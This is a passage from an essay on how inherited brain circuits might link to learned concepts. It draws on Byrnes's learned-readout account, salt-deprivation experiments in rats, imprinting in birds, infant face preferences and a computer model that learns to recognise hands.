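Lehrman's objection is a good reason to ask which experiences an experiment has excluded, but it does less to weaken the distinction between a detector and a learned concept. That distinction requires only that the wiring from the eye reach the right place without the mouse having to learn what a hawk is. Almost every wild mouse grows up with some light, so natural selection can favor a circuit that needs light to finish developing. Where a particular mouse's cortex will store a particular concept isn't predictable in the same way.

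### Faces in the primate midbrain

Turner's example of something the genome can detect is a cute face, and for years the superior colliculus seemed like a place where primates might do this. In *Neuronal responses to face-like and facial stimuli in the monkey superior colliculus*, Nguyen, Matsumoto and colleagues (2014) found that neurons there responded fastest to three dark blobs on a bright oval, and attributed this to a pathway that bypasses the visual cortex. In *A Prototypical Template for Rapid Face Detection*, Le, Le and colleagues (2020) proposed that the colliculus might be an innate face detector.

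Yu, Katz and colleagues tested the idea more directly in *Short-latency preference for faces in the primate superior colliculus* (2023, published in *Neuron* in 2024). They showed two adult macaques 150 pictures of faces, bodies, hands, fruit and vegetables, and manufactured objects, matched for contrast, size and fineness of detail. Of the 222 neurons they recorded, about half distinguished between the categories within 60 milliseconds, and nearly all of those preferred faces. By then, a classifier trained on the neurons' activity could tell faces from other things with 80% accuracy. Neurons in the temporal cortex usually take 80 to 100 milliseconds to show such preferences.

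The researchers then injected a drug to shut down part of the lateral geniculate nucleus, the main relay from the eye to the visual cortex. Neurons in the colliculus largely stopped responding to pictures of any kind. Their preference for faces should have survived if the colliculus got its information about faces straight from the eye. No known connection runs from the relay to the colliculus in primates, so the signals probably pass through the primary visual cortex. Katz, Yu and Krauzlis (2024), in *Visual activity in primate superior colliculus depends on visual cortex*, note that the primate colliculus receives only an estimated 10% of the fibres from the retina.

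This makes it hard to argue that the adult monkey's midbrain detects faces independently of the cortex, but it leaves open what the cortex contributes. Since the responses to hands and objects disappeared too, the cortex might only supply the activity that the colliculus needs to respond at all, while the colliculus itself distinguishes faces from other things. Yu and colleagues favour a larger role for the cortex. Their model, built from simple edge filters like those of the primary visual cortex, separated faces from other pictures with about 80% accuracy, while a model of the relay alone did much worse.

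The preference could be innate, because the primary visual cortex has an orderly map in a predictable place, and the genome could perhaps connect a crude face detector to it. If so, Byrnes would be wrong that inherited circuits can't use the visual cortex in this way. But the preference could equally be learned, because the model learned its filter weights from labelled pictures and the macaques had seen faces all their lives. In The Transmitter's *Newly found circuit through visual cortex powers first look at faces*, the neuroscientist Vlad Ayzenberg, who was not involved in the study, says the same result in newborn monkeys would have settled whether the preference is innate. Newborn babies do turn towards face-like patterns, but recordings from adults can't show which circuit makes them do it. For now, the mouse's response to looming is a much safer example of an innate detector than the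 primate's response to faces.

### News of a spider

A detector of either kind needs its cue to reach a sense organ. Byrnes says he gets nervous when somebody tells him there is a spider behind him, although he can't see or feel it. The spider detector in his midbrain has nothing to respond to because his eyes are pointing the wrong way. The warning does reach his ears, and from there the inferior colliculus, which processes sound in the midbrain. An innate circuit could pick out a scream by its pitch and roughness, but no feature of sound distinguishes sentences about spiders from other sentences, and the same warning would sound completely different in Finnish.

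Byrnes attributes his reaction to a learned circuit that the detector has trained. Without something like it, a calm warning about a spider would affect him no more than any other calm remark.

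## Learned readouts trained by innate signals

In Byrnes's account, people inherit only half of the connection between the concept of a spider and the fear of spiders. The inherited half runs from a small group of cells outside the cortex to the innate circuit. The other half consists of connections from many cortical neurons to those cells, and experience sets the strengths of these connections. When a real spider appears, the innate detector starts the fear reaction and sends the cells a teaching signal. The cells then strengthen their connections from whichever cortical neurons are active at that moment, some of which carry the concept "spider". After enough encounters with spiders, a remark about one can make the cells fire, and the inherited connection carries their signal to the innate circuit.

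This arrangement is a *learned readout*, which Byrnes calls a "thought assessor" or "short-term predictor". In *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* (2024), he suggests that the brain has hundreds of them, mostly in parts of the striatum and amygdala, and that each predicts one bodily reaction, such as salivation or nausea. The genome has to specify where a readout's teaching signal comes from and where its output goes. Both are in predictable places, so the readout can work even if the address and code of "spider" differ between people.

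### The learning rule

In the simplest version, the readout's output is

*y* = *w*·*x*

and each experience changes the weights by

Δ*w* = *η*(*t* − *y*)*x*.

Here *x* lists the activities of the cortical neurons that connect to the readout, and *w* lists the strengths, or weights, of those connections. The output *y* is the readout's prediction of the innate reaction, and the teaching signal *t* is what the output should have been. The learning rate *η* determines how much one experience can change the weights. The error is *t* − *y*, and because it is multiplied by *x*, only connections from active neurons change.

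Suppose a readout has three inputs, which represent a spider, a dark corner and a daydream. Its weights start at 0 and *η* is 0.5.

| Experience | *x* (spider, dark corner, daydream) | *t* | *y* | Weights afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A spider in a dark corner | (1, 1, 0) | 1 | 0 | (0.5, 0.5, 0) |
| A dark corner with no spider | (0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | (0.5, 0.25, 0) |
| A spider in the open | (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 0.5 | (0.75, 0.25, 0) |

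After the first experience, the dark corner is as frightening as the spider, because the two came together. The next two experiences start to separate them. If the person now imagines a spider, so that the spider input has a strength of 0.8, the output is 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6, and the innate circuit gets a fairly strong spider signal even though no spider is present.

The rule also works when a second brain uses the same patterns after a rotation *R*, a case where a fixed wire failed. Each change to the weights is a multiple of the current input. If both brains start with zero weights and have the same experiences, the first will end up with weights *w* and the second with *Rw*. Since *Rw*·*Rx* equals *w*·*x*, both readouts give the same output, even if they rely on different neurons. For the same reason, a readout that keeps learning can follow a code that drifts, if teaching signals arrive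 often enough.

A weighted sum can also separate two concepts that share neurons. In the first example of a code, the pattern 1, 0, 1, 1 meant "colleague" and 0, 1, 1, 0 meant "student". Weights of 1, −1, 0 and 1 give an output of 2 for a colleague and −1 for a student. But if the cortex encoded the two concepts so that no weighted sum could separate them, this readout could not learn to tell them apart, however good its teaching signal was.

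Psychologists have used rules of this kind since 1972, when Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed one to explain conditioning. *Decisions bias future choices by modifying hippocampal associative memories* fits a version that updates one cue at a time to the behaviour of human volunteers. In the version above, the inputs share one error, so a cue that adds no information gains no weight. If the spider input already predicts the reaction perfectly, a cobweb that always appears with the spider will never become frightening. Conditioning experiments have found the same effect, called *blocking*, in animals.

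### Why the fear doesn't wear off

The imagined spider poses a problem because the detector detects nothing, so the teaching signal should be 0. The error is then −0.6, and the weight from the spider input drops from 0.75 to 0.51. After six such thoughts, the output would be only about 0.06.

The daydream input makes this worse. If it is active at a strength of 1 whenever a spider is imaginary, the readout can learn to use it as a safety signal. With enough experience of real and imaginary spiders, the weights will settle at 1 for the spider input and −0.8 for the daydream input. A real spider then produces an output of 1, and an imagined one produces 0.8 − 0.8 = 0. A perfectly trained readout would therefore never react to an imagined spider, but people can keep frightening themselves with thoughts of spiders for years.

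In Byrnes's main remedy, the innate circuit sometimes enters what he calls "defer-to-predictor mode", in which it treats the readout's output *y* as correct and reacts accordingly. The teaching signal *t* then equals *y*, so the error is zero and the weights don't change. False alarms also go uncorrected in this mode, so the circuit must sometimes overrule the readout, for instance after the person has turned round and looked carefully at a bare wall. The account therefore needs an innate rule for when to defer, and the rule has to be simple enough for a circuit that has no concept of imagination.

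Byrnes also thinks that the innate circuits influence what the cortex attends to and how fast the readouts learn. When something scuttles across the floor, the midbrain turns the eyes towards it, so the cortex is likely to be representing a spider, rather than something unrelated, when the teaching signal arrives. If the same event briefly raises the learning rate, the readout will learn mostly from moments when the detector fired. If *η* is 0.5 when the detector fires and 0.01 otherwise, it would take more than a hundred imagined spiders to halve the reaction. The disadvantage is that a needless fear of dark corners would also last much longer.

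Animals lose conditioned reactions when the expected event stops happening, but the learning rule is too simple to describe how. Ivan Pavlov found that a dog's conditioned salivation could disappear after food repeatedly failed to follow the signal, then return after a rest. If unlearning only reduced the weights, the salivation would not return without retraining. At least part of the original connection seems to survive while something else suppresses it, which would also help explain why old fears come back so easily.

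### A lever that predicts salt

In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, Robinson and Berridge (2013) describe an experiment that tests whether an innate circuit can use a learned prediction in a way that the animal has never had a chance to learn. They put 12 rats one at a time in a chamber where a metal lever sometimes came out of the wall with a distinctive sound, and a tube then squirted salt water into the rat's mouth. The water was about three times as salty as seawater, and the rats gaped in disgust. A lever on the opposite wall, with a different sound, predicted sugar water, and a third lever predicted nothing. Pressing the levers had no effect on what came out of the tube.

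The rats soon approached and nibbled the sugar lever, but they turned away from the salt lever and sometimes pressed themselves against the far wall. After at least 50 pairings, the researchers injected the rats one night with a diuretic and a hormone that together imitate a severe shortage of sodium. Laboratory rats eat plenty of salt, so they had presumably never been in this state.

The next day, the researchers presented the levers without any liquid. The rats approached the salt lever the first time it appeared, and within seconds they were sniffing, grasping and nibbling it. They pressed it more than ten times as much as on any previous day. One rat went to the right part of the wall before the lever came out. Their behaviour towards the sugar lever barely changed, and they still ignored the lever that predicted nothing, so the injections hadn't simply made them more interested in levers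 generally. Towards the end of the salt lever's appearances, over 80% of the rats also made mouth movements that normally accompany a pleasant taste, such as sticking out the tongue.

The rats first tasted the strong salt water in their new state after the test, and they now reacted to it mostly with pleasure. That night they drank an average of 20.7 millilitres of a weaker salt solution, compared with 2.7 before the injections. After five days with free access to salt, they received no more injections and saw the lever again without any liquid. The lever had lost much of its attraction, even though they had not tasted the strong solution since the day of the test.

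The rats must have learned that the lever meant salt, since no gene refers to metal levers. But they had no chance to learn that strong salt is pleasant when the body lacks sodium. If their brains had stored only a single learned value for the lever, that value would have been strongly negative, and the rats would have kept avoiding the lever until they tasted the salt again.

### How the lever changed its value

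Byrnes explains the result with a readout that predicts the taste of salt. The taste supplies the teaching signal, and the readout learns to respond to the cortical pattern for the lever. Its output is the same whether or not the rat needs salt. The hypothalamus and brainstem combine this output with the body's sodium level, using an innate rule that expected salt is good when sodium is low and bad when it is plentiful.

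Let *y* be the predicted saltiness, and let *s* be −1 when sodium is normal and +1 when it is low. If the innate circuit sends the cortex a signal of *s* × *y*, then a prediction of 0.9 produces −0.9 before the injections and +0.9 after them, although no weight has changed. The computational model *Reward Bases* (2024) uses a similar idea for dopamine neurons. It learns a separate value for each type of reward and scales the values according to the state of the body. Unlike standard reinforcement learning, the model reproduces quick changes in dopamine activity when rats have had enough of one food.

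Recordings from the midbrain fit the idea of an innate rule. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports that the activity of rats' dopamine neurons usually fell below its resting level when the rats tasted salt. After sodium depletion, the same taste produced peaks larger than those the researchers had previously seen for sugar. In a separate group of rats, Robinson and Berridge found that a marker of recent neural activity rose most sharply when the rats both needed salt and saw the salt lever. This pattern appeared in several reward-related areas, including the one that contains these dopamine neurons.

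Dayan and Berridge (2014) describe the salt experiment differently in *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning*, using a distinction from machine learning. A *model-free* learner stores how good a cue has been in the past, while a *model-based* learner also represents what the cue leads to and can recalculate the cue's value. They argue that the rats must have predicted that the outcome would be salty, not just unpleasant, which makes the process model-based by their definition.

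The simplest model they consider goes back to Pavlov. The lever might activate some of the same sensory areas as salt itself, so that the brain responds to the lever partly as if it were salty. This could explain why pigeons peck differently at a key that predicts food than at one that predicts water. But the substitution is never complete. When the arrival of another rat predicts food, a hungry rat grooms the newcomer instead of trying to eat it.

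Dayan and Berridge concede that nobody has yet proposed a full algorithm for the change in value. They discuss an earlier attempt, *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (2009), in which a factor *κ* adjusts a cue's learned value to suit the body's state. In one version, a learned value of *r* becomes *r* + log *κ*, where *κ* is 1 in the state in which the animal learned. If *r* is −2, raising *κ* to 20 changes the value to about +1. But the same adjustment would raise the value of a worthless lever from 0 to about 3, even though the rats ignored that lever. The brain would have to apply *κ* only to cues for salt, which again raises the question of how it identifies them.

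Byrnes objects to the label "model-based" because it covers both the cortex's learned predictions and an innate rule about salt, which he thinks have almost nothing in common. The dispute is partly about words, because both accounts need a learned prediction of saltiness and something that makes its value depend on the body. But Byrnes also makes a more definite claim about where in the brain that dependence on the body arises. In *Inner Alignment in Salt-Starved Rats* (2020), an early version of his account that he now considers mistaken in many details, he rejected the idea that the cortex could have the reward system evaluate imaginary situations. The real reward depends on hormones, thousands of pain receptors and several regions below the cortex, and he could not see how a brain would simulate all of these for a hypothetical meal.

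Dayan and Berridge mention a 1982 result that supports his view of where the innate rule is located. Wirsig and Grill removed the neocortex from rats and found that the animals could still change how they valued what they had learned about salt. The operation would remove a plan in the cortex but leave an innate rule in the hypothalamus or brainstem intact. However, the result also makes the salt experiment weaker evidence for a readout of cortical concepts, because if rats can do something similar without a neocortex, the link between the lever and salt may not need the cortex either. A metal lever is also much simpler to recognise than a colleague.

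Byrnes also doubts his own explanation because the rats may have been slightly short of salt at times earlier in their lives, and their ordinary food was probably a little salty. They could have learned that salt tastes better at such times and generalised to the strong solution. He considers this less likely than his main account but worth testing. Earlier learning is even harder to rule out in experiments on hunger. Robke, Arbab and colleagues (2024), in *Value-Driven Adaptations of Mesolimbic Dopamine Release*, found that a cue for food triggered less dopamine release in rats that were full, before they could learn anything new about the cue. But every rat has eaten on a full stomach at the end of a meal, so it has had plenty of chances to learn how rewarding food is when it is full.

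### Actions with distant results

Rats often fail a task similar to the salt experiment. Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine describe hungry rats that learned to press a lever for sugar water and pull a chain for food pellets. When the researchers tested them thirsty instead, with both devices disconnected, the rats pressed the lever no more often than they pulled the chain. Other rats that had previously drunk sugar water while thirsty did prefer the lever. So rats seem to have to learn the value of sugar water when thirsty, but not the value of salt when they lack sodium.

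Byrnes thinks the main difference is delay. In the salt experiment, the squirt came as soon as the lever withdrew, whereas the thirsty rats would have had to press the lever, walk to a dispenser and open a flap. He suggests that readouts for bodily reactions respond mostly to what is about to happen. A much larger readout, which predicts how good or bad a plan is overall, can respond to results further in the future. But it learns from past experience, so it can't predict the effect of a new bodily state.

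Balleine found evidence for this by accident. Some rats that had learned to get food while hungry kept pressing the lever when they were full, but they tended not to open the flap, where food was only a moment away. The smell of food might have explained the difference, but a later experiment that directly tested the effect of distance also found that rats needed experience more for actions further from the food.

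In a 1983 experiment by Dickinson and Nicholas, rats that suddenly needed salt pressed a lever more, even though they had to walk to get a drink. The increase was the same whether the lever had previously given them salt water or plain water. This seems to conflict with Byrnes's account, but he proposes that the cage itself had come to predict salt. The innate circuit therefore made the rat more likely to do whatever it was thinking of doing, and pressing the lever was an obvious thing to do. On this reading, a readout can motivate an animal without indicating which action will help.

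Dickinson had a similar experience on holiday in Sicily. He ate watermelon one afternoon, drank too much wine that evening and was sick. The next morning he still wanted watermelon and set off cheerfully to find more. He did not feel nauseous until he could see the stalls, and he gagged when he took a bite.

In January 2026, Byrnes added that he had oversimplified. He pointed out that after the bite, even the abstract idea of eating watermelon would probably have turned Dickinson's stomach. Some readouts for bodily reactions must therefore respond to distant or abstract thoughts, at least in humans. He suggests that nausea may have several readouts, and that one with access to direct sensations can help train another with access to imagination. The scientist who blushes at an email is also reacting to such a thought, since the colleague who sent it may be in another country and she is blushing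 at what she thinks he now believes.

### Many teaching signals

A readout couldn't learn to predict salt in particular if the brain trained everything with a single success signal. So the salt account requires separate teaching signals, and some of the best evidence that brains have them comes from fruit flies.

Flies learn about smells in the *mushroom body*, which has about 2,000 cells that respond to smells in each half of the brain. In 2013, Sophie Caron and her colleagues reported that each cell takes its input from a nearly random handful of the fly's roughly 50 smell channels. The cells that represent a particular smell therefore differ between flies, much as the cells that represent a concept differ between people (premise 3). But the output side is arranged in a way that hardly varies from fly to fly. In 2014, Yoshinori Aso and colleagues mapped its 15 compartments, each with its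 own output neurons and dopamine neurons.

Sugar activates dopamine neurons in some of these compartments, and electric shock activates those in others. If the dopamine arrives just after a smell, it weakens the connections between the cells that responded to the smell and that compartment's output neurons. Since some output neurons promote approach and others avoidance, the fly comes to like or dislike the smell. This is very close to Byrnes's arrangement, with unpredictable inputs, inherited outputs and a separate teaching signal for each compartment. It differs from the simple rule in that the connections weaken instead of growing stronger and the dopamine neurons don't just signal an error. A fly's smells are also very different from human concepts.

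In songbirds, a teaching signal can track the quality of the bird's own song rather than food or pain. A young male zebra finch memorises an adult's song and then practises until his own resembles it. Vikram Gadagkar and colleagues (2016) sometimes played a burst of noise over part of a finch's song. Dopamine neurons that connect to a song-learning region became less active after the noise, and more active when the bird expected noise but heard his own song clearly. Most of the neighbouring neurons that connect elsewhere didn't respond this way, so the signal goes mainly to the part of the brain that can use it.

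Mammals also seem to have more than one kind of dopamine signal. In mice, the dopamine neurons that connect to the rear of the striatum respond more to threatening or unfamiliar things than to rewards. William Menegas and colleagues (2018) found that these neurons train the animal to avoid threats.

Behavioural evidence comes from blocking, in which an animal normally learns little about a new cue if an old one already predicts the reward. Dayan and Berridge describe an experiment in which blocking weakened when the new cue came with a different reward of equal value. Readouts for particular outcomes would have had two errors to learn from, the absence of the old reward and the appearance of the new one, whereas a readout of value alone would have had none.

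### Which cues a readout can use

A readout with connections from every part of the cortex would be slow to learn which ones matter. The genome can't specify which neurons will represent a particular concept, but it can limit a readout to certain kinds of input, because sensory regions are in predictable places.

John Garcia and Robert Koelling demonstrated such a limit in 1966. They gave rats sweetened water from a spout that set off a light and a click at each lick. Some of the rats then became ill from X-rays or a toxin, and others got electric shocks. Both groups had encountered the same cues, but the rats that had been ill later avoided sweet water and would still drink plain water with the light and click. The rats that had been shocked did the opposite.

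The learning rule can produce this bias if each input *i* has its own learning rate, so that Δ*w<sub>i</sub>* = *η<sub>i</sub>*(*t* − *y*)*x<sub>i</sub>*. Suppose that *η* is 0.5 for taste and 0.05 for sound in a readout that predicts nausea. After one illness, the sweet taste has a weight of 0.5 and the click 0.05. The bias is unlikely to come from the rats' earlier experience of food affecting their stomachs, because Gemberling and Domjan found a similar bias in rats that were one day old. The bias also suits how each species feeds. Quail, which find food by sight, readily learn to avoid water of a particular colour after an illness.

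Fear of snakes is harder to explain this way, because the cortical neurons that represent snakes and flowers are in the same sensory region. Michael Cook and Susan Mineka (1990) showed laboratory-raised rhesus monkeys edited videotapes of other monkeys. Observers who saw a monkey react fearfully to a toy snake and calmly to artificial flowers became afraid of snakes. Those who saw the same reactions swapped became afraid of neither. Monkeys learned equally quickly to use a picture of either one as a signal for food, so the flowers weren't simply harder to notice or remember.

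One explanation is that the monkeys had an innate detector for snake-like shapes, too weak to cause fear by itself. The detector could raise the learning rate whenever such a shape was in view, so that another monkey's alarm had a lasting effect. The genome would then have made one learned concept easier to fear than another without encoding where either is in the cortex. This mechanism would not work for a sexual rival or a debt, because neither has a characteristic shape to detect.

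### Whether concepts are bound to the body from the start

One reader objected in a comment under *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome* that concepts are tied to the older control circuits from the start. If so, the connection needs no special readout. On this account, the link is *interoception*, the sense of the body's internal state, and a concept becomes tied to the older circuits by helping the cortex predict signals such as a racing heart. Turner still wanted evidence that this extends to abstract concepts, but he thought it reasonable to suspect that the genome has more access than his post had allowed.

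Byrnes considered a related mechanism in 2020. If the cortex constantly predicts its inputs, the genome could specify a connection from the tongue to one place in the cortex and a second connection carrying the prediction back out from the same place. The outgoing connection would be active whenever the animal expected or imagined salt. He had seen no independent evidence for this and doubted that the cortex's output neurons carry such predictions, but he was reluctant to rule it out because evolution tends to use any method that works.

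There is some evidence that the cortex predicts the state of the body. Yoav Livneh and colleagues (2020) recorded from the insular cortex, which receives signals from the internal organs, in hungry and thirsty mice. When a mouse saw a cue for food or water, activity there shifted briefly towards the pattern that normally appears after the animal has eaten or drunk its fill. The cortex seemed to be predicting a state that the body would not reach for some time. The researchers concluded that part of this prediction depends on signals from the amygdala.

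The rival account can use the same learning rule as Byrnes's, with heart rate as the teaching signal *t*. Suppose the cortex predicts heart rate from the activity *x* of its other neurons, and corrects the prediction whenever the actual rate differs. The prediction would appear in a part of the insular cortex that the genome can locate, and an inherited connection could carry it to an innate circuit. The comment is therefore right that evolution could have given innate circuits access to learned concepts without having to find them. But this connection would carry only a prediction that the heart was about to race, which could be because of a man with a knife, a flight of stairs or a first kiss.

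The two accounts differ on whether the cortex needs a separate structure to turn what it knows into a bodily reaction. In 1995, Antoine Bechara and colleagues studied a woman whose amygdala had been destroyed on both sides by a rare disease. They repeatedly showed her coloured slides and sounded a loud horn after one of the colours. She could say afterwards which colour went with the horn, and the horn itself made her palms sweat, but the colour never did. In a patient with damage to the hippocampus, the right colour did make his palms sweat, but he couldn't say which one it was.

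The woman had the knowledge and the innate reaction but lacked the link between them. Byrnes would expect this if the amygdala contains the readout. If the cortex linked concepts to bodily reactions simply by learning to predict those reactions, her knowledge of the horn should have been enough. But her disease had probably begun in childhood, so her cortex may have needed a working amygdala to form such links in the first place.

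## Imprinting, faces, hands and kin: concepts learned from an innate cue

Adults keep encountering real spiders, so an innate spider detector can keep training its readout for life. Other cues are reliable only for a while. On a gosling's first day, the large thing moving nearby is almost always its mother, but a few weeks later it could be any goose on the lake. If the gosling's brain uses this cue early to pick out the pattern that stands for its mother, the bird can still recognise her when the cue no longer helps.

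For this to work, the cue must accompany its target more often than it accompanies anything else the animal meets at that age. The animal also has to be attending to the target when the cue appears, or the readout will learn about something else. Learning then has to stop or slow down, because later coincidences could otherwise overwrite what the readout has learned.

Learning can work even when the cue is unreliable. Under the simple learning rule described earlier, if learning is slow, the readout's response to a pattern settles near the average teaching signal that came with it. Suppose an innate mother detector fires 30% of the time when the mother is in view and 5% of the time when the gosling looks at anything else (both numbers are invented). If the patterns for different things don't overlap, the readout will settle at about 0.3 for the mother and 0.05 for everything else. An innate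 circuit that responds when the readout exceeds 0.15 would then respond to the mother every time, even though the detector that trained the readout misses her 70% of the time.

This works only if the detector's mistakes are spread over many things. If one particular boot also sets it off 30% of the time, the readout will respond to the boot exactly as it does to the mother.

### Imprinting

In the 1930s, Konrad Lorenz hatched goslings in an incubator and found that they followed him as if he were their mother. In *filial imprinting*, a young bird learns the features of one object, usually its mother, and then tries to stay close to it. Lorenz thought imprinting could happen only during a short critical period and lasted for life.

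In *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 13. Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, Byrnes sketches how a readout he labels "MOMMY" could produce this. The genome gives the readout mainly visual inputs. Between 13 and 16 hours after hatching, the optic tectum (the bird's version of the superior colliculus) sends the readout a teaching signal whenever something in view looks roughly like a mother. After this critical period, the error signal is always zero, so the weights stop changing.

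The innate circuits can then use the readout's output to reward the gosling for being near the object and looking at it, or for planning to get near it. Since goslings also imprint on boots and boxes, Byrnes concludes that the tectum's test can't be very selective. He offers the sketch as practice in thinking about such algorithms and says he hasn't read deeply in the literature on imprinting.

Experiments on chicks support his separation of a crude innate detector from a learned preference. In the 1980s, Gabriel Horn, Mark Johnson, Johan Bolhuis and their colleagues hatched chicks in the dark and later let them choose between a stuffed jungle fowl and a rotating red box. Chicks that had seen neither came to prefer the fowl within about a day, as long as they had been active, for example by running in a wheel. They were also attracted to a stuffed polecat, and to a fowl with jumbled body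 parts if its head and neck were intact. Giorgio Vallortigara and colleagues (2005) found a similar preference for the way animals move. Newly hatched chicks approached a group of dots that moved like a walking hen, but they liked dots that moved like a walking cat just as much.

The learned preference depends on a different part of the brain. When Horn's group damaged a small region of the forebrain, chicks lost their preference for a red box they had imprinted on, but could still develop the preference for the fowl. There is also evidence for the reward in Byrnes's sketch. Patrick Bateson and Ellen Reese (1969) found that day-old chicks and ducklings would learn to step on a pedal that turned on a flashing light of the kind they imprint on. It is less clear that the detector is in the tectum, because Vallortigara's group found that in chicks with no visual experience, lifelike movement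 activated the septum and the preoptic area, next to the hypothalamus.

Byrnes's account of the critical period fits the evidence less well. The figure of 13 to 16 hours matches Eckhard Hess's result from the 1950s with mallard ducklings, which he encouraged to follow a decoy around a circular runway. Ducklings of that age scored best, but ducklings of other ages also imprinted to some extent. Later experiments showed that the period has no fixed end. Chicks that spend their first days in the dark remain able to imprint for longer, and a chick that lives alone may become attached to the pattern on the walls of its pen. Bateson suggested that imprinting itself ends the period, because a bird that knows one object well avoids strange ones and so gets few chances to learn about them. If so, the genome might not need to specify when learning stops.

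The learning also doesn't always stop permanently. In 1967, Eric Salzen and Cornelia Meyer reported that chicks which had lived with one coloured object for three days, and then with another, came to prefer the second. Bolhuis and a colleague found in 1988 that chicks that imprinted on a red box first would transfer their preference to a stuffed fowl, but chicks that imprinted on the fowl first mostly stayed with it. If the error signal were zero after the first day, neither group should have changed. The results make more sense if the readout can still learn and the innate detector continues to favour anything with a head and neck.

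Early learning about mates seems harder to change. Klaus Immelmann had Bengalese finches raise male zebra finches, then kept the males with zebra finch females for months or years. Many bred with these females, but when they could choose between the two species, they still tended to court Bengalese finches. Later work found that a male's first experience of courtship could still alter this preference after he left his foster parents.

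### Faces

Johnson moved from studying chicks to studying babies. In 1975, Carolyn Goren and colleagues had reported that newborns with a median age of nine minutes turned their eyes and heads further to follow a drawing of a face than to follow one with the same features scrambled. Johnson, John Morton and others successfully repeated the experiment with babies less than an hour old.

Johnson and Morton (1991) proposed two processes. *Conspec*, which is present at birth and probably lies below the cortex, contains rough information about the arrangement of a face and turns the baby's eyes towards anything that matches. *Conlern*, a system in the cortex, learns what particular faces look like from the examples that Conspec brings into view. Babies largely stop following the drawings in this way at four to six weeks, which Johnson and Morton took as a sign that the cortex was starting to control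 where they looked.

Researchers have found it hard to establish how much Conspec contains. Francesca Simion, Viola Macchi Cassia and colleagues found that newborns prefer patterns with more elements in the upper half, even if the patterns look nothing like a face, so a general preference for top-heavy patterns might be enough to explain why newborns prefer faces. But Teresa Farroni and colleagues (2005) found that newborns lost their preference for an upright face-like pattern when its blobs were lighter than the background. The preference came back when the researchers put a dark spot inside each light blob, like the pupil in the white of an eye. Top-heaviness alone wouldn't predict these results. The difference may not matter much to a baby, since most top-heavy things that come close to a newborn are faces.

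Yoichi Sugita (2008) raised infant macaques for 6 to 24 months without letting them see any faces. They still preferred photographs of faces to photographs of objects, and they could distinguish between human faces as well as between monkey faces. He then let each monkey see faces of only one of the two species for a month. Afterwards, the monkeys were good at telling apart faces of the species they had seen but had marked difficulty with the other.

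As in chicks, the learning period seems to have begun only once the animals had the right experience. However, the monkeys raised by carers in welders' masks, whose scans showed no normal face patches, looked more at hands than at faces. Nobody has fully explained why they lacked the preference for faces that Sugita found, so it is uncertain how much of that preference a macaque has without experience of faces.

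In humans, delayed visual experience can do lasting harm. Richard Le Grand and colleagues (2001) tested 14 people who were born with dense cataracts in both eyes and had surgery between two and six months of age. At least nine years later, they could tell apart faces with different eyes or mouths about as well as other people, but they were worse at noticing differences in the spacing between features.

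Other parts of face learning can change much later. Adults who had been adopted from Korea by French families between the ages of three and nine recognised European faces better than Asian ones, as people born in France do. Early experience may set up the face-recognition system without determining which faces it recognises best.

Conspec improves the cortex's training examples, but this alone does not connect a baby's concept of her father's face to the innate circuit that makes her feel comforted. Conspec's blob detector could help make that connection if it also sent a teaching signal to a readout, as in Byrnes's account of imprinting. Johnson and Morton's evidence is about where babies look, so it can't show whether such a signal exists.

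### Hands and gaze

Babies learn to recognise hands within months, although hands are small, change shape constantly and rarely stand out from their surroundings. *From simple innate biases to complex visual concepts* (Ullman, Harari and Dorfman, 2012) uses a computer model to show how a simple cue could make this possible. The cue is a *mover event*, in which something moves up to a stationary object and causes it to move or change.

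The model divides a video into small square cells. It registers a mover event when a cell is still for at least two seconds, motion enters and leaves it within a second, and the cell is then still for another two seconds but looks different from before. For example, when someone picks up a cup, the cell that contained the cup now shows the table. The model can detect this without a concept of a cup or a hand.

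The training and test videos totaled about 65 minutes and showed people walking, gesturing and moving objects. Image patches taken around mover events contained a hand about 65% of the time. The researchers compared this rate with the rates for other cues that might direct a learner to hands, using the 2,500 strongest candidates for each cue.

| Cue | Candidates that contained a hand |
|---|---|
| Mover events | 64.7% |
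| Any motion | 16.8% |
| Image features typical of people | 1.8% |
| Regions that stand out visually | 0.5% |
| Regions likely to contain some object | 0.2% |

For mover events, the candidates were a random selection, because the model doesn't rank them.

The researchers used these patches to train a standard image classifier. At first, 97% of the things it identified as hands were hands, but it found only 2% of the hands in the videos, mostly those grasping something. Two more procedures helped it find others. The model tracked each hand it had found for up to two seconds and added the new shapes to its examples. It also learned to find hands from their surroundings, by following a chain of features from the face through the shoulder and arm. A hand with an unfamiliar shape could be in a familiar position, and vice versa, so each procedure supplied examples for the other. After three rounds,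 the model did almost as well as a version trained on hands that people had labeled.

By then the classifier could recognise an empty hand waving in the air, which would never have produced a mover event. The concept had become much broader than the cue, even though more than a third of the original examples were wrong. The wrong examples probably had little in common with one another, so the classifier couldn't learn a consistent pattern from them.

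A baby might instead learn about hands by watching her own. The model did much worse when Ullman and colleagues trained it on videos of people's own hands, filmed from near their heads. With the threshold set to find 2% of freely moving hands, only about 15% of the model's identifications were correct, compared with 97% after training on mover events. The videos showed adults' hands in good conditions, so a baby's view might be even less informative.

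The model then used the same events to learn where people were looking. People usually look at an object as they reach for it, so the model paired an image of the person's face at the start of each mover event with the direction from the face to the object. To estimate a new person's gaze direction, it averaged the directions stored with the ten most similar faces, giving more weight to closer matches. The researchers trained it on seven actors and tested it on an eighth, repeating this for each actor. Its accuracy approached that of two human observers, though the researchers excluded 80 of the 887 test images because the model found no face or both observers were wrong by more than 30 degrees.

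Once a baby can follow someone's gaze, she can attend to the same things as her carer. Marblestone notes in Asterisk that this is useful for learning to imitate and to understand other minds. One crude cue could thus start a long sequence in which each concept helps the baby learn the next.

The model shows that mover events are sufficient for this kind of learning, but it doesn't show that babies use them. It relied on a ready-made face detector, and its videos came from a stationary camera and showed only a few actors. Ullman and colleagues leave open whether sensitivity to mover events is itself innate or learned very early. They suggest testing the theory by letting infants or young monkeys watch an artificial device that regularly moves objects. If the theory is right, infants should come to expect the device to behave like a hand, and the regions of the monkeys' brains that respond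 to hands should start responding to the device.

### Kin

In 1891, the anthropologist Edward Westermarck proposed that people who live closely together in early childhood are rarely attracted to each other as adults. For most of human history, such people were mostly siblings.

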